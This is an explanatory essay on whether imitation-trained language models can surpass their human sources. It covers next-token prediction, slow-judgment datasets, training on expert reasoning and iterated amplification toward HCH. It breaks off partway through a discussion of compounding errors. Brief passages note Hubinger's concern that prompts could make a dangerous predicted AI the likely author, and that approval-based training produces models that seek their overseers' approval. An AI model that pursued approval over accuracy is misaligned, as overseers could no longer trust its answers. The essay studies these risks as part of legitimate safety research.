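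The second text looks more useful, but it may not contain better ideas. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a prompt can specify only what someone would observe. We can ask for the continuation of a report that claims to solve a problem, or one that respected researchers have praised, but we cannot directly ask for one that is correct. If most reports that make such claims are wrong, a good predictor will probably write a wrong one. It may also continue the prompt as fiction or a joke.

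Hubinger and colleagues think that better prompts could improve the model's answers a great deal, perhaps to the level of what a group of very capable people could achieve in five years under perfect conditions. The group need not exist, because the model only has to predict what it would write. But they argue that prompting can only get the model to produce what some conceivable person or group could. If no plausible author has an ability, a model predicting human authors won't show it, even if the model has it.

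This limit is partly a choice. AI-written text is now common, so a model could also predict what a more capable AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues reject this approach because the predicted AI might be dangerous. They warn that a request for something far beyond human ability could make an AI the most likely author, even if the prompt never mentions one.

### Learning causes in order to predict the text

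Some texts are harder to predict than to write. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base an argument on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*. Their example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never discovered the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's data to show that planets move in ellipses.

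Suppose a model trained only on texts from before 1602 has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Brahe wrote down what he saw in the sky, but the model has to give the position without looking, and it has to predict when Mars will seem to stop and move backwards. Every improvement in its astronomy lowers its loss, so the training target rewards the model for knowing more astronomy than Brahe did.

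Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about medicine in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*. A report describes a patient's confusion and tremors, then gives the patient's blood ammonia level. The doctor had read the test result, but the model has to infer it from the symptoms. An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses a list in which each product of two prime numbers comes before the primes themselves. A person can write such a list by multiplying 53 and 61 to get 3,233, but a model that reads from left to right gets 3,233 first and has to factor it.

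This is consistent with the proof that an exact copier cannot beat its best source, because the proof compares the copier with the source as it was when it produced the record. Brahe was looking at the sky when he wrote his journal, so the copier cannot match the journal any better than he did. But it could do far better than Brahe would have done without looking, and that is the comparison that matters for a forecast.

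The argument is about what training rewards, which may differ from what a model learns. In a discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter objected that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function favours. Another noted that a perfect predictor of web text would have to factor the huge numbers used in encryption, and saw no reason to expect existing kinds of model to become that good. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who say that a model has no use for abilities beyond those of the people it imitates. His narrower claim, that a model would have a use for such abilities, seems logically right to me, but it leaves open how far any real model will get.

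Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the Brahe example. They trained a model to predict the next position of each planet in simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. It became very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravity, but its predictions were poor. When they looked for a formula that fitted these predictions, they found a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The model seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

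A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that what a model learns depends on how much of the orbit it is given. With a long stretch of past positions, a model learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only the last two positions, it learned something like Newton's mechanics. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, but they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to calculate the next position using Newton's laws.

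These results support a modest version of the Brahe argument. A model that fits ellipses has learned something Brahe did not know, purely by predicting positions. But prediction alone did not lead the model to the deeper theory when a shallower one predicted just as well. The simulations were also easier to learn from than Brahe's records, because they gave exact positions of the planet and its sun, while Brahe recorded where Mars appeared from a moving Earth.

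Cunningham's fourth mechanism, better prior assumptions, is closely related. Two learners with the same data can draw different conclusions if they expect different patterns, and a model's expectations may sometimes fit the world better than ours. Research since the 1950s has found that simple statistical formulas could beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few pieces of information. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people for this reason. Models have since done original work in mathematics, but their developers also trained them with external checks, so this work does not settle what copying alone can teach.

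### What a model knows and what it is trained to say

Suppose a model trained on old astronomical records has learned to predict Venus's position better than any astronomer of the time. Cunningham compares two prompts. One is the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" The other is the start of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", for the model to finish.

The first prompt looks like a question to an astronomer, so the model should give the astronomer's answer, including any mistakes. The second looks like an observation, so the model should give its best estimate of where Venus will actually be. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but the prompts call for different kinds of text, and training has rewarded the model for matching each kind.

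The Brahe argument and the limit that Hubinger and colleagues describe can both be true. A person could write Brahe's journal, so a model that predicts people can produce its next entry before anyone has made the observation. But if we ask the same model which law governs the motion of Mars, it should answer as an astronomer of 1601 would. No author in its training data knew the law, so a correct explanation would be a poor prediction of what any of them would say.

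The same thing can happen when many people share an error. As with the bat puzzle, a model that can work out the right answer still achieves its lowest loss by giving the popular wrong one as often as people do. Being able to solve the problem may help it predict which writers will get the answer right, but training does not reward it for correcting the others.

People could sometimes get at the hidden knowledge indirectly. Cunningham suggests asking the model to complete observations for many different dates and then looking for a pattern in the results, though a person would still have to find the law behind them. This works only for things that people observe and write down. There is no journal of correct answers to moral questions, or of which untried research plans would have succeeded, so a model cannot be prompted to continue one.

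Cunningham's fifth mechanism is that people also know things they cannot easily put into writing. Many people can tell a good summary from a bad one but would struggle to write a good one. A model that learns from their written summaries misses some of this knowledge, while a model that learns from their ratings can pick it up and then search for a summary that would score highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on ratings to human ones 70 per cent of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the people who wrote the summaries may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

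## Collecting the judgments people reach after more time

A developer who wants considered judgment can ask people to think for longer, record what they conclude and train a model to copy it. This changes the training data but not the training method.

A slow judgment is an answer a person gives after time for reasoning, research or discussion. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading. It calls an answer that takes about 30 seconds or less a fast judgment. Websites collect huge numbers of fast judgments as clicks and likes, but a student choosing an online lecture might prefer the opinion of someone who has checked its facts.

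Slow judgments take a lot of work to collect. If finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, a million such evaluations would take about 2,500 years of full-time work.

### Predicting slow answers from fast ones

Evans and colleagues proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and training a model on both to predict the slow ones. A person's first guess on a very easy question is usually also their final answer, and on a very hard question they may be as unsure after ten minutes as at the start. If a model could learn to recognise these cases, it would need slow judgments mainly for the questions in between.

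To test this, they recruited volunteers through social media for two tasks. In one, volunteers estimated, without looking anything up, the probability that a quantity was below a given number, for instance that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they estimated the probability that a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, with a search engine to help.

For an estimation question, each volunteer had 15 seconds to give a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium answer, and another 180 seconds to reach a slow one. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The volunteers made 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political claims.

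Write h(q, u, 2) for the slow answer of person *u* to question *q*, and ĥ(q, u, 2) for the model's prediction of it. The loss was the mean squared error over the set *T* of slow answers held back for testing:

(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]².

Evans and colleagues also hid most of the slow answers in the training data, to imitate a developer who could collect only a few. The table gives the lowest error any of their algorithms achieved in each case, followed by two simple rules for comparison.

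| | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| All slow answers kept for training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% kept | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% kept | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Always predict the truth with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

An error of 0.138 corresponds to missing a person's answer by about 37 percentage points, and an error of 0.098 to missing it by about 31. On political claims, the best algorithm was only about 2 points closer to people's answers than the 50 per cent rule. Predicting the truth did worst, because the target was what people concluded, and they were often unsure or wrong.

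The algorithms lost only about a third of their advantage over the 50 per cent rule when 97 per cent of the slow answers were hidden. Evans and colleagues called their own dataset a poor test of the proposal, despite this encouraging result. Their main reason was that the fast and slow answers were too alike. A fast answer can easily stand in for a slow one if the person hardly changed their mind. People were also free to stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds.

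Most people also answered only a few questions, so the algorithms could hardly tell differences in skill from noise. There were too few questions for a model to learn much from their wording. In most cases, the algorithm with the lowest error ignored both the wording and the person, and used only people's answers to the same question. It therefore can't make useful predictions for questions nobody has answered yet, which is where a developer would most want them. A current language model would interpret the questions far better than anything Evans and colleagues could train on so little data.

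### When more time makes people more accurate

The value of slow judgments depends on how much people improve with time. In an earlier pilot that Evans described in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, paid participants had up to 320 seconds for an estimation question and 540 for a political claim. Accuracy on the estimation questions rose from 59 per cent for the quickest judgments to 79 per cent for the slowest, but accuracy on the political claims rose only from 56 to 65 per cent.

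Confidence also rose, and on the political claims it rose too far. Suppose someone first answers 50 per cent to everything, which gives a squared error of 0.25. After some research they are 90 per cent sure of each answer, and are right 65 per cent of the time. Their squared error is now 0.65 × 0.1² + 0.35 × 0.9² = 0.29, so their probabilities are worse even though they know more. In the pilot, squared error on political claims likewise tended to rise with time. A model that copied the probabilities people gave after more time would also learn their overconfidence.

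In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) gave ten students harder estimation questions, such as how many people in Dhaka use a smartphone. The students had 30 seconds for a first answer and then eight minutes with a search engine, although they could not find the answer itself online. Their later answers were significantly better than their first ones. But in 17 of the 55 trials with a final answer, that answer was still a pure guess. In another six, students looked up one part of the question, such as the population of Dhaka, and guessed another, such as the share of people with a smartphone.

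Extra time seems to help less on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, gave five such questions to 3,667 people under various conditions. People with no time limit got 2.2 of the five right on average, and people who had to answer within five seconds got 1.5. But people who had to think for at least 10 seconds still averaged 2.2, and those who had to think for at least 20 seconds averaged 2.3.

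Paying for correct answers or asking for a written explanation raised the average to about 2.5. A short training exercise worked best, raising it to 3.2. In the exercise, people answered three questions that illustrated other common biases, read why the tempting answers were wrong, and summarised what they had learned. An hour might have done more than twenty seconds. Still, learning to distrust a first answer helped most, and that is closer to a new reasoning standard than to extra time.

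Doctors show a similar pattern. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, telling doctors to slow down made them take longer but did not improve their diagnoses. Better results have come from deliberate reflection, in which doctors list the findings that support their first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those they would expect but do not see, then do the same for alternative diagnoses. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that rank it among the most reliable ways to improve accuracy. Even this does not always work. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tried a short and a long version of guided reflection with 186 students, and neither improved their accuracy.

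Looking for more information can make people less accurate. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles and professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. In one experiment, people judged an article, searched online and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

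Before paying people to think longer, a developer should check that the extra time improves their answers. It is more likely to help when people can split a question into parts, look up reliable facts and follow a method suited to the problem. If the available sources repeat the same false claim, research can lead people who had varied doubts to make the same error, and their answers are then worse for training a copying model than their original guesses.

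### Training on experts' written reasoning

An expert's worked solution records the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so a model might learn to apply the same reasoning to new questions. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues tried this with 50 mathematics problems in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025). They asked former mathematics contestants to solve the problems and write out their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on the solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems.

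The model solved 5.5 per cent of them on a single attempt. The researchers revised the solutions three times, marking mistakes and fresh starts, adding simple special cases, and ordering the steps as someone might discover them. The scores were then 5.0, 3.9 and 4.5 per cent. When they trained the same model on 50 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that produces long reasoning, it solved 19.3 per cent. Models usually learn that kind of reasoning through automatic scoring.

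Errors do not explain why the human solutions did worse, since a model trained on 50 of QwQ's solutions that ended in a wrong answer still scored 21.2 per cent. Du and colleagues suggest that the people wrote in too many different styles for a model to learn from so few examples. They also point out that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so the text leaves out much of the search.

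*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports similar results for smaller models in mathematics and programming. Training on reasoning written by a model often worked better than training on correct human reasoning, even when every model-written example ended in a wrong answer. Rewording the human reasoning to sound more like the model's improved the results. But performance fell steadily as the researchers introduced more errors, so the quality of the steps still mattered.

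Experts' written solutions leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found that training a model to copy such solutions directly made it worse at reasoning, so they had the model expand each solution first. In the version for models that already reason at length, one copy of the model is given only the problem and proposes the next token. Another copy, which is also given the expert's solution, accepts the token if it assigns it a high enough probability and otherwise supplies its own. The resulting text follows the expert's ideas but reads like the model's own work.

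A model that can see the solution may also cheat, by jumping to a result it knows is coming without deriving it. To discourage this, the training loss at each token is

D(p‖T) − γ D(p‖N),

where *p* gives the probabilities of the model in training, *T* those of a copy that sees the full solution, and *N* those of a copy that sees only the intermediate results. The first term pulls the model toward the full reasoning. The second, with a weight γ between 0 and 1, pushes it away from the sort of text that a model writes when it knows the results but not the reasons for them.

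With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this method raised the chance of finding at least one right answer in 128 attempts by up to 31 per cent, though someone or something still has to pick out that answer. The trained models also matched their earlier performance with about half as many tokens. One training set contained 669 olympiad problems with solutions by a coach of the American team. These problems require proofs, so a program cannot score them by comparing a final answer. Mendes and colleagues note that new expert solutions can cost more than $1,000 each, so a million of them could cost over a billion dollars.

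The evidence outside mathematics is thinner. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) found that adding experts' reasons to the training data did not consistently make models better at classifying medical reports. Experts' reasoning may be more useful as an example for a model to consult. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks up two similar cases, with experts' discussions of them, before it writes about a new one. Doctors who did not know the source of each text rated the system's discussions above the original experts'. The system also searched the medical literature and used a strong reasoning model, so the examples may account for only a small part of this result.

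### A higher limit that stays where it is

The proof that an exact copier cannot beat its best source holds however long the sources think. If each source has an hour, the limit is what the best of them achieves after an hour. A developer can therefore raise the limit by replacing fast answers with better slow ones.

The gain can be large when extra time changes the most common answer. If ten minutes with a pencil made "59" the most common answer to the bat puzzle, a copier at a low temperature would go from always wrong to always right and still answer in seconds. Evans and colleagues point out that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could have superhuman abilities, even if no single judgment were better than a person's.

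But the target is only as good as the judgments those people reached. If most of them still believe after an hour that a 7 has one chance in eleven, copying their answers more exactly will not correct the mistake. Lower temperatures and a better mix of specialists can still remove some errors, as they do with fast answers. To improve the target itself, the developer has to pay people to think for longer or teach them a better method. The trained model contributes to that work only if people use it to help them think. Iterated amplification uses the model this way to try to improve the target in each round.

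## Training on what a person concludes with the model's help: the amplification procedure

People who can hand parts of a question to capable assistants often give better answers than they would alone. In iterated amplification, the assistants are copies of the model in training. A person answers questions with the copies' help, and the model then trains on those answers. This should make the model a better assistant, so the person's next answers can be better too. The training target can therefore improve without the developer paying anyone to think for longer.

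Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training procedure and tested it on small problems. They hoped the procedure would eventually work for tasks that nobody can perform or judge alone, such as setting economic policy. Training a model on the actual outcomes of such decisions would be very slow, because the feedback would take years to arrive.

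### The procedure

The amplified system, Amp(X), is a person H working with several copies of a model X. To answer a question, H writes a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.

X then learns to give that final answer directly, without H or the subquestions. This step is called distillation. The 2018 version uses ordinary supervised learning for it, as in copying recorded answers.

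A person could never answer enough questions to train X this way, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. H′ only has to learn which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole problem.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a question *Q* with the help of X. The software saves the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), where each Qᵢ is a subquestion from H, each Aᵢ is the answer from X, and *A* is H's final answer.
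2. H′ trains to predict everything H wrote in the transcripts, which means the subquestions and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. The software saves only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains to predict these final answers from the questions alone.

H has to supply transcripts throughout training, because X's answers keep changing. If H′ were trained only on transcripts of H handling poor subanswers, it might not handle good ones well.

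At the start, X gives random answers, so H ignores them and answers whatever questions are easy enough to answer alone. The first round is therefore just copying, as one commenter on Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* pointed out. Once X has learned the easy answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers next.

Cotra's example starts at a later stage, with a model that can already do a personal assistant's job about as well as H. H asks one copy to find a time for a client's team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget. Because the copies do these jobs quickly, H can make better decisions than H could alone, and the next version of the model learns to reproduce those decisions.

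### A permutation worked by hand

The first test problem in the 2018 paper is small enough to do on paper. Arrange eight numbers in a cycle:

1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 8 → 6 → 1

σ(x) is the number that follows *x*, and σᵏ(x) is the number *k* steps after *x*. For example, σ(1) is 3 and σ²(1) is 5. The task is to find σᵏ(x) for any *k* from 2 to 63.

H can look up any single step and always gets the right answer. For longer jumps, H uses two rules:

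σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

H jumps *k* steps, jumps another *k* steps from where the first jump landed, and adds a single step if the total number of steps required is odd.

Suppose X has already learned jumps of two and three steps, and H wants to know where five steps from 1 lead. H asks X where two steps from 1 lead, which is 5, and then where two steps from 5 lead, which is 7. H then looks up the single step from 7, which leads to 4. Counting one step at a time from 1 gives the same result (3, 5, 2, 7, 4).

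After X has trained on answers like this one, it can jump five steps at once. H can then find where eleven steps from 1 lead by asking three more questions. Five steps from 1 lead to 4, five steps from 4 lead to 5, and one step from 5 leads to 2.

H asks at most three questions each time. Without help from X, H can use them only for single steps, and so can get no further than the third step. The table shows the longest jump each system can make if every round of training succeeds.

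| Round | X at the start | H with help from X | A copy of H working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 31 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 63 | 3 |

A patient person could count 63 steps, but the limit of three questions represents the limits on time and attention that people face with harder problems.

H would need 63 look-ups to break a 63-step jump down to single steps, and each further round would roughly double that number. During training, H splits the question only once, and X answers the two 31-step jumps directly because it learned them in the previous round.

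X does not have to use H's method either, because training rewards it only for the right final answer. It might find a shortcut, such as noticing that 63 steps around a cycle of eight numbers end in the same place as one step back. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

X can help with a subquestion only if it has trained on similar questions, so the training questions must include the kinds of subquestion that H will ask. If the software picked *k* evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3 per cent of the questions would be about jumps of two or three steps, which all longer jumps depend on. In the experiment, jumps of 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 steps instead each made up a fifth of the questions.

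### Why the model stays behind its target

The rounds in the table are a simplification. In the experiment, X trained on jumps of all lengths at the same time, though it mastered the short ones first. X copied the amplified system imperfectly, so it was less accurate than that system at every length.

The amplified system was slightly less accurate on long jumps than X was on jumps of half the length, because it needed two right answers from X. If X is right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, H gets two right answers about 98 per cent of the time. As X becomes more reliable on short jumps, H becomes more reliable on long ones, which gives X better answers to learn from.

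The proof about copying still applies, so an exact copy of Amp(X) would do no better than Amp(X). But Amp(X) contains X, the model trained to copy it, so every improvement in X can also improve Amp(X).

Training could become unstable because the target depends on the model being trained. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues used a slowly changing version of X to answer the subquestions, with parameters averaged over roughly the last thousand training steps. They also started with small problems, such as permutations of eight numbers, and made them larger whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. The largest permutations had 64 numbers.

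### The toy experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five tasks. The last column shows how many times the training process called on H.

| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The number *k* steps along | Two jumps of half the length, plus one step if needed | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by two others | Find the value of each of the two, then combine them | 6,000 |
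| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | A total over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

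For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the true answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower to learn. OpenAI said at the time that it aimed to match ordinary training with less information and did not expect to beat it.

Amplification needed less outside information than ordinary training but about twice as much computation per question. Although X still had to train on a huge number of questions, H′ and X produced the answers. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both models. X trained on each answer about ten times before the software discarded it, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them.

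A hand-written program, not a person, played H in these experiments and split every question by a fixed rule. The results show that a model can learn from a target it helps to produce, even when nobody supplies the final answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that people can split up realistic questions, or that a model could learn to imitate the messier ways people would do so.

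They also expected realistic tasks to need many more examples from H, because H′ might have to be a good language model. Learning to split a question with X's help should still be easier than learning to answer it alone.

### Where value judgments enter

A permutation problem has one right answer, but most questions people care about also involve values. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could copy people's opinions of the designs, but these may be far from the best possible judgment. It could also learn from how earlier systems turned out, but each new result would take about ten years.

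With amplification, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions splits into smaller ones. To judge usefulness, copies of X could work out which groups of passengers each design serves, how many people it can carry and how often it will break down. To estimate the cost, they could look up what similar projects cost to build and maintain.

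Many of these subquestions are factual, but combining the answers requires value judgments. The city has to decide how to compare benefits to different people, how much risk to accept, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Christiano and colleagues split this last question into the interest rate, the return on other uses of the money, and how much people care about the present compared with the future.

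Suppose one design costs $100 million more to build but saves $6 million a year in maintenance for 30 years. If the city discounts future money at 3 per cent a year, the savings are worth about $118 million today, and the expensive design is better. At 5 per cent they are worth only about $92 million, and the cheaper design is better. Copies of X can estimate interest rates, but they can't look up how much the city should care about its future residents.

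When X trains on H's final verdict, it learns from the facts and the value judgments together. The definition of a good transit system is implicit in the subquestions H asks and in how H weighs the answers, and nobody writes it down separately. If a program could measure the quality of a design, the developer would not need H and could search for the model that best predicted that measurement.

### The limit: people consulting people

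If distillation worked perfectly, X would match the amplified system exactly at the end of every round. After the first round, X would answer as H does alone. After the second, it would answer as H does with help from copies of H. After the third, those copies would have helpers of their own.

If H consults two helpers each time, X stands in for a team of 1 person after the first round, 3 after the second, 7 after the third and 2ⁿ − 1 after round *n*. Ten rounds would give the equivalent of a 1,023-person team, although H never has to work with more than two helpers and nobody has to assemble the team.

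If this continued until the answers stopped changing, X would satisfy the equation

X = Amp(X).

H would then give the same answer after consulting X as X gives immediately. Christiano (2018) calls this limit HCH, short for *Humans Consulting HCH*, the title of his essay. He describes a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

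HCH is one way to define considered judgment precisely. Christiano thought it was the best definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", although he said it had plenty of problems. No real model would reach HCH, because that would take an infinitely large model with unlimited data and training time (Hubinger 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*).

The chain of consultations may also never produce an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy of him, and no one answers it. One commenter on the essay suggested that Hugh should answer any question he can and split the others into easier ones. To prove a theorem, he might decide that he needs three smaller results and ask a separate copy to prove each one. If the questions keep getting easier, some copy will eventually be able to answer without help.

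The permutation rule makes the questions easier by shortening the jumps, but H's full rule for the shortest-path task repeats the original question. To find the first point on a route, H asks X for that point, compares the reply with a randomly chosen neighbour and keeps whichever seems better. The answers improve because H checks them against the network.

Without such checks, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose Hugh answers the question "Does this remedy work?" by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. A machine that always answers yes and one that always answers no would both satisfy the equation. Another commenter worried about an answer so persuasive that everyone who reads it gives the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined when questions do not reduce to easier ones. He said that someone would have to rule out the bad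 solutions, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself.

A practical system also has to stop at some point. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes a version in which everyone in the tree shares a fixed budget of calls, with HCH as the case where the budget is unlimited. Ought also describes a relay, in which each person works on the question for a while and leaves notes for the next.

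The same commenter asked Christiano to imagine a limited tree with ten levels of people, where each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the level below. The full tree would contain more than 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass on references to other helpers. He added that most people were less optimistic.

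The commenter replied that one day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. I think this is the main difficulty. Three million years of work is plenty if people can divide a discovery into day-long pieces and explain each piece in writing, but it may be useless if the discovery depends on an understanding that takes one person years to build.

### Copying the answer or rewarding closeness to it

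Distillation trains X to do in one step what H and several copies of X did in many, which is sometimes impossible. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) gives multiplication as an example. To find 384 × 19, a model can split the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, keep splitting until only single digits and multiples of ten remain, and add the results. But a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even if it trains on the correct answers. More generally, a tree of subquestions can grow exponentially, and no model can always compress such a tree into one step.

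If the copy is going to be imperfect, the developer has to decide which imperfections matter. In the 2018 experiments, X simply copied the amplified answer *A*, with the usual loss

−log X(A|Q).

The alternative is to let X write its own answer, score it by how close it comes to *A*, and use reinforcement learning to raise the score. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward like this instead of direct copying.

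The correct answer to 384 × 19 is 7,296. Suppose X writes it one digit at a time and cannot get every digit right. One version of X always gets the last three digits right but picks the first at random from 1 to 9, so its loss is ln 9, or about 2.2. Another always gets the first digit right but picks each of the other three at random, so its loss is 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9. Copying therefore favours the first version, although its answer is usually wrong by at least a thousand. A score based on numerical distance would favour the second, whose answer is never wrong by more than 703.

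A program can measure the distance between two numerical answers, but if the answers are reports on two transit designs, somebody has to decide which differences between the reports are important, and H might need X's help to do that.

The two methods can also lead to different answers when H is inconsistent. As with the bat puzzle, copying trains X to reproduce the whole mixture of H's answers, while giving X a point for every match pushes it toward H's most common answer.

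A developer could also skip the comparison and ask H to rate X's answer, again with help from other copies of X. People can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had, so X might learn more this way than by copying. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a related method, in which two copies of a model each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers.

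But Hubinger shows that rewarding approval generally changes the procedure's limit from HCH to a tree in which people alternate with models that try to win the approval of the people they answer to. The behavior of such a tree is much harder to predict.

He notes one possible way to recover HCH: H works out an answer before seeing X's, then scores X's answer only by its distance from H's own. Training on this score does not reproduce a mixture of answers, so it recovers HCH exactly only if H always gives the same answer to the same question. It also gives up the main advantage of approval, because X loses points for having a better idea than H.

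In his essay on HCH, first posted in 2016, Christiano said he did not know but guessed that a system trained by reward could probably become as capable as its learning method allowed, while one trained to predict H's answers probably could not.

After training, the developer can keep both the quick model and the slow amplified one. Evans and colleagues suggest using the quick answer when X is confident and splitting the question when it is not. This works only if X's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

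### Whether several copies beat one

The procedure works only if a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy, an assumption Christiano and colleagues state explicitly. Otherwise, Amp(X) is no better than X, and X can't improve by learning from it.

In OpenAI's example of protecting a computer network, the person, H, must be able to split the job into parts, such as considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. H must also be able to do the smallest parts alone, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

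Christiano and colleagues argue that coordinating copies should be easier than managing a team of people. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a job is hard to do in parallel. They have no careers or rivalries to manage, because each one trains only to answer the question it is given. The team can also be very inefficient and still be useful, because X can learn from ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one.

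Small gains can add up only if distillation preserves them. Ten rounds that each improve performance by 10 per cent would multiply it by about 2.6. But if X lost 10 per cent each time it copied the result, each round would multiply performance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and X would slowly get worse.

The procedure needs a stronger assumption to reach very high levels of ability. In Cotra's version of this assumption, some people are above a threshold of general ability, so that with enough time, memory and similarly capable assistants, they could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

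As evidence for the basic assumption, Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often do much better than individuals. This is reasonable support for the early rounds, when X is no more capable than H, but later H may be coordinating copies that are better at the task than H is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a cautionary result from a related case, in which an AI critic outperformed individual people at checking answers, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

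H could then hand over some of the coordination too, including the choice of subquestions. Models can learn to coordinate. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to divide long tasks among separate calls to a language model. The trained models then handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer than their training tasks, with no human coordinator. But they learned from tasks with known answers that a program could score. The transit problem has no such answers, and the more of the coordination H hands over, the less H's own judgment determines what counts as a good design.

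## How amplification fails, and how it has done on real tasks

Amplification builds an answer from many smaller ones, and this can go wrong in several ways. Small errors can add up and leave the final answer noticeably worse than its parts. Some questions don't split into parts that a person can judge separately, so every part may look right while the whole is wrong. The model may get subquestions unlike those it trained on, and its answers then get worse higher up the tree. The final answer may also depend on a single mistake deep in the tree that spot checks almost never catch.

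### Errors that add up

Errors add up across a tree of helpers just as they do when one model works through a long task. In a tree with six levels, where everyone above the bottom level consults two helpers, the final answer may depend on 63 steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁶³, or about 53 per cent.

A vote at each step helps a great deal. If three copies of the model do the step and the majority decides, the step fails only when at least two copies get it wrong. The probability of this is

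3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the whole answer is then right about 98 per cent of the time.

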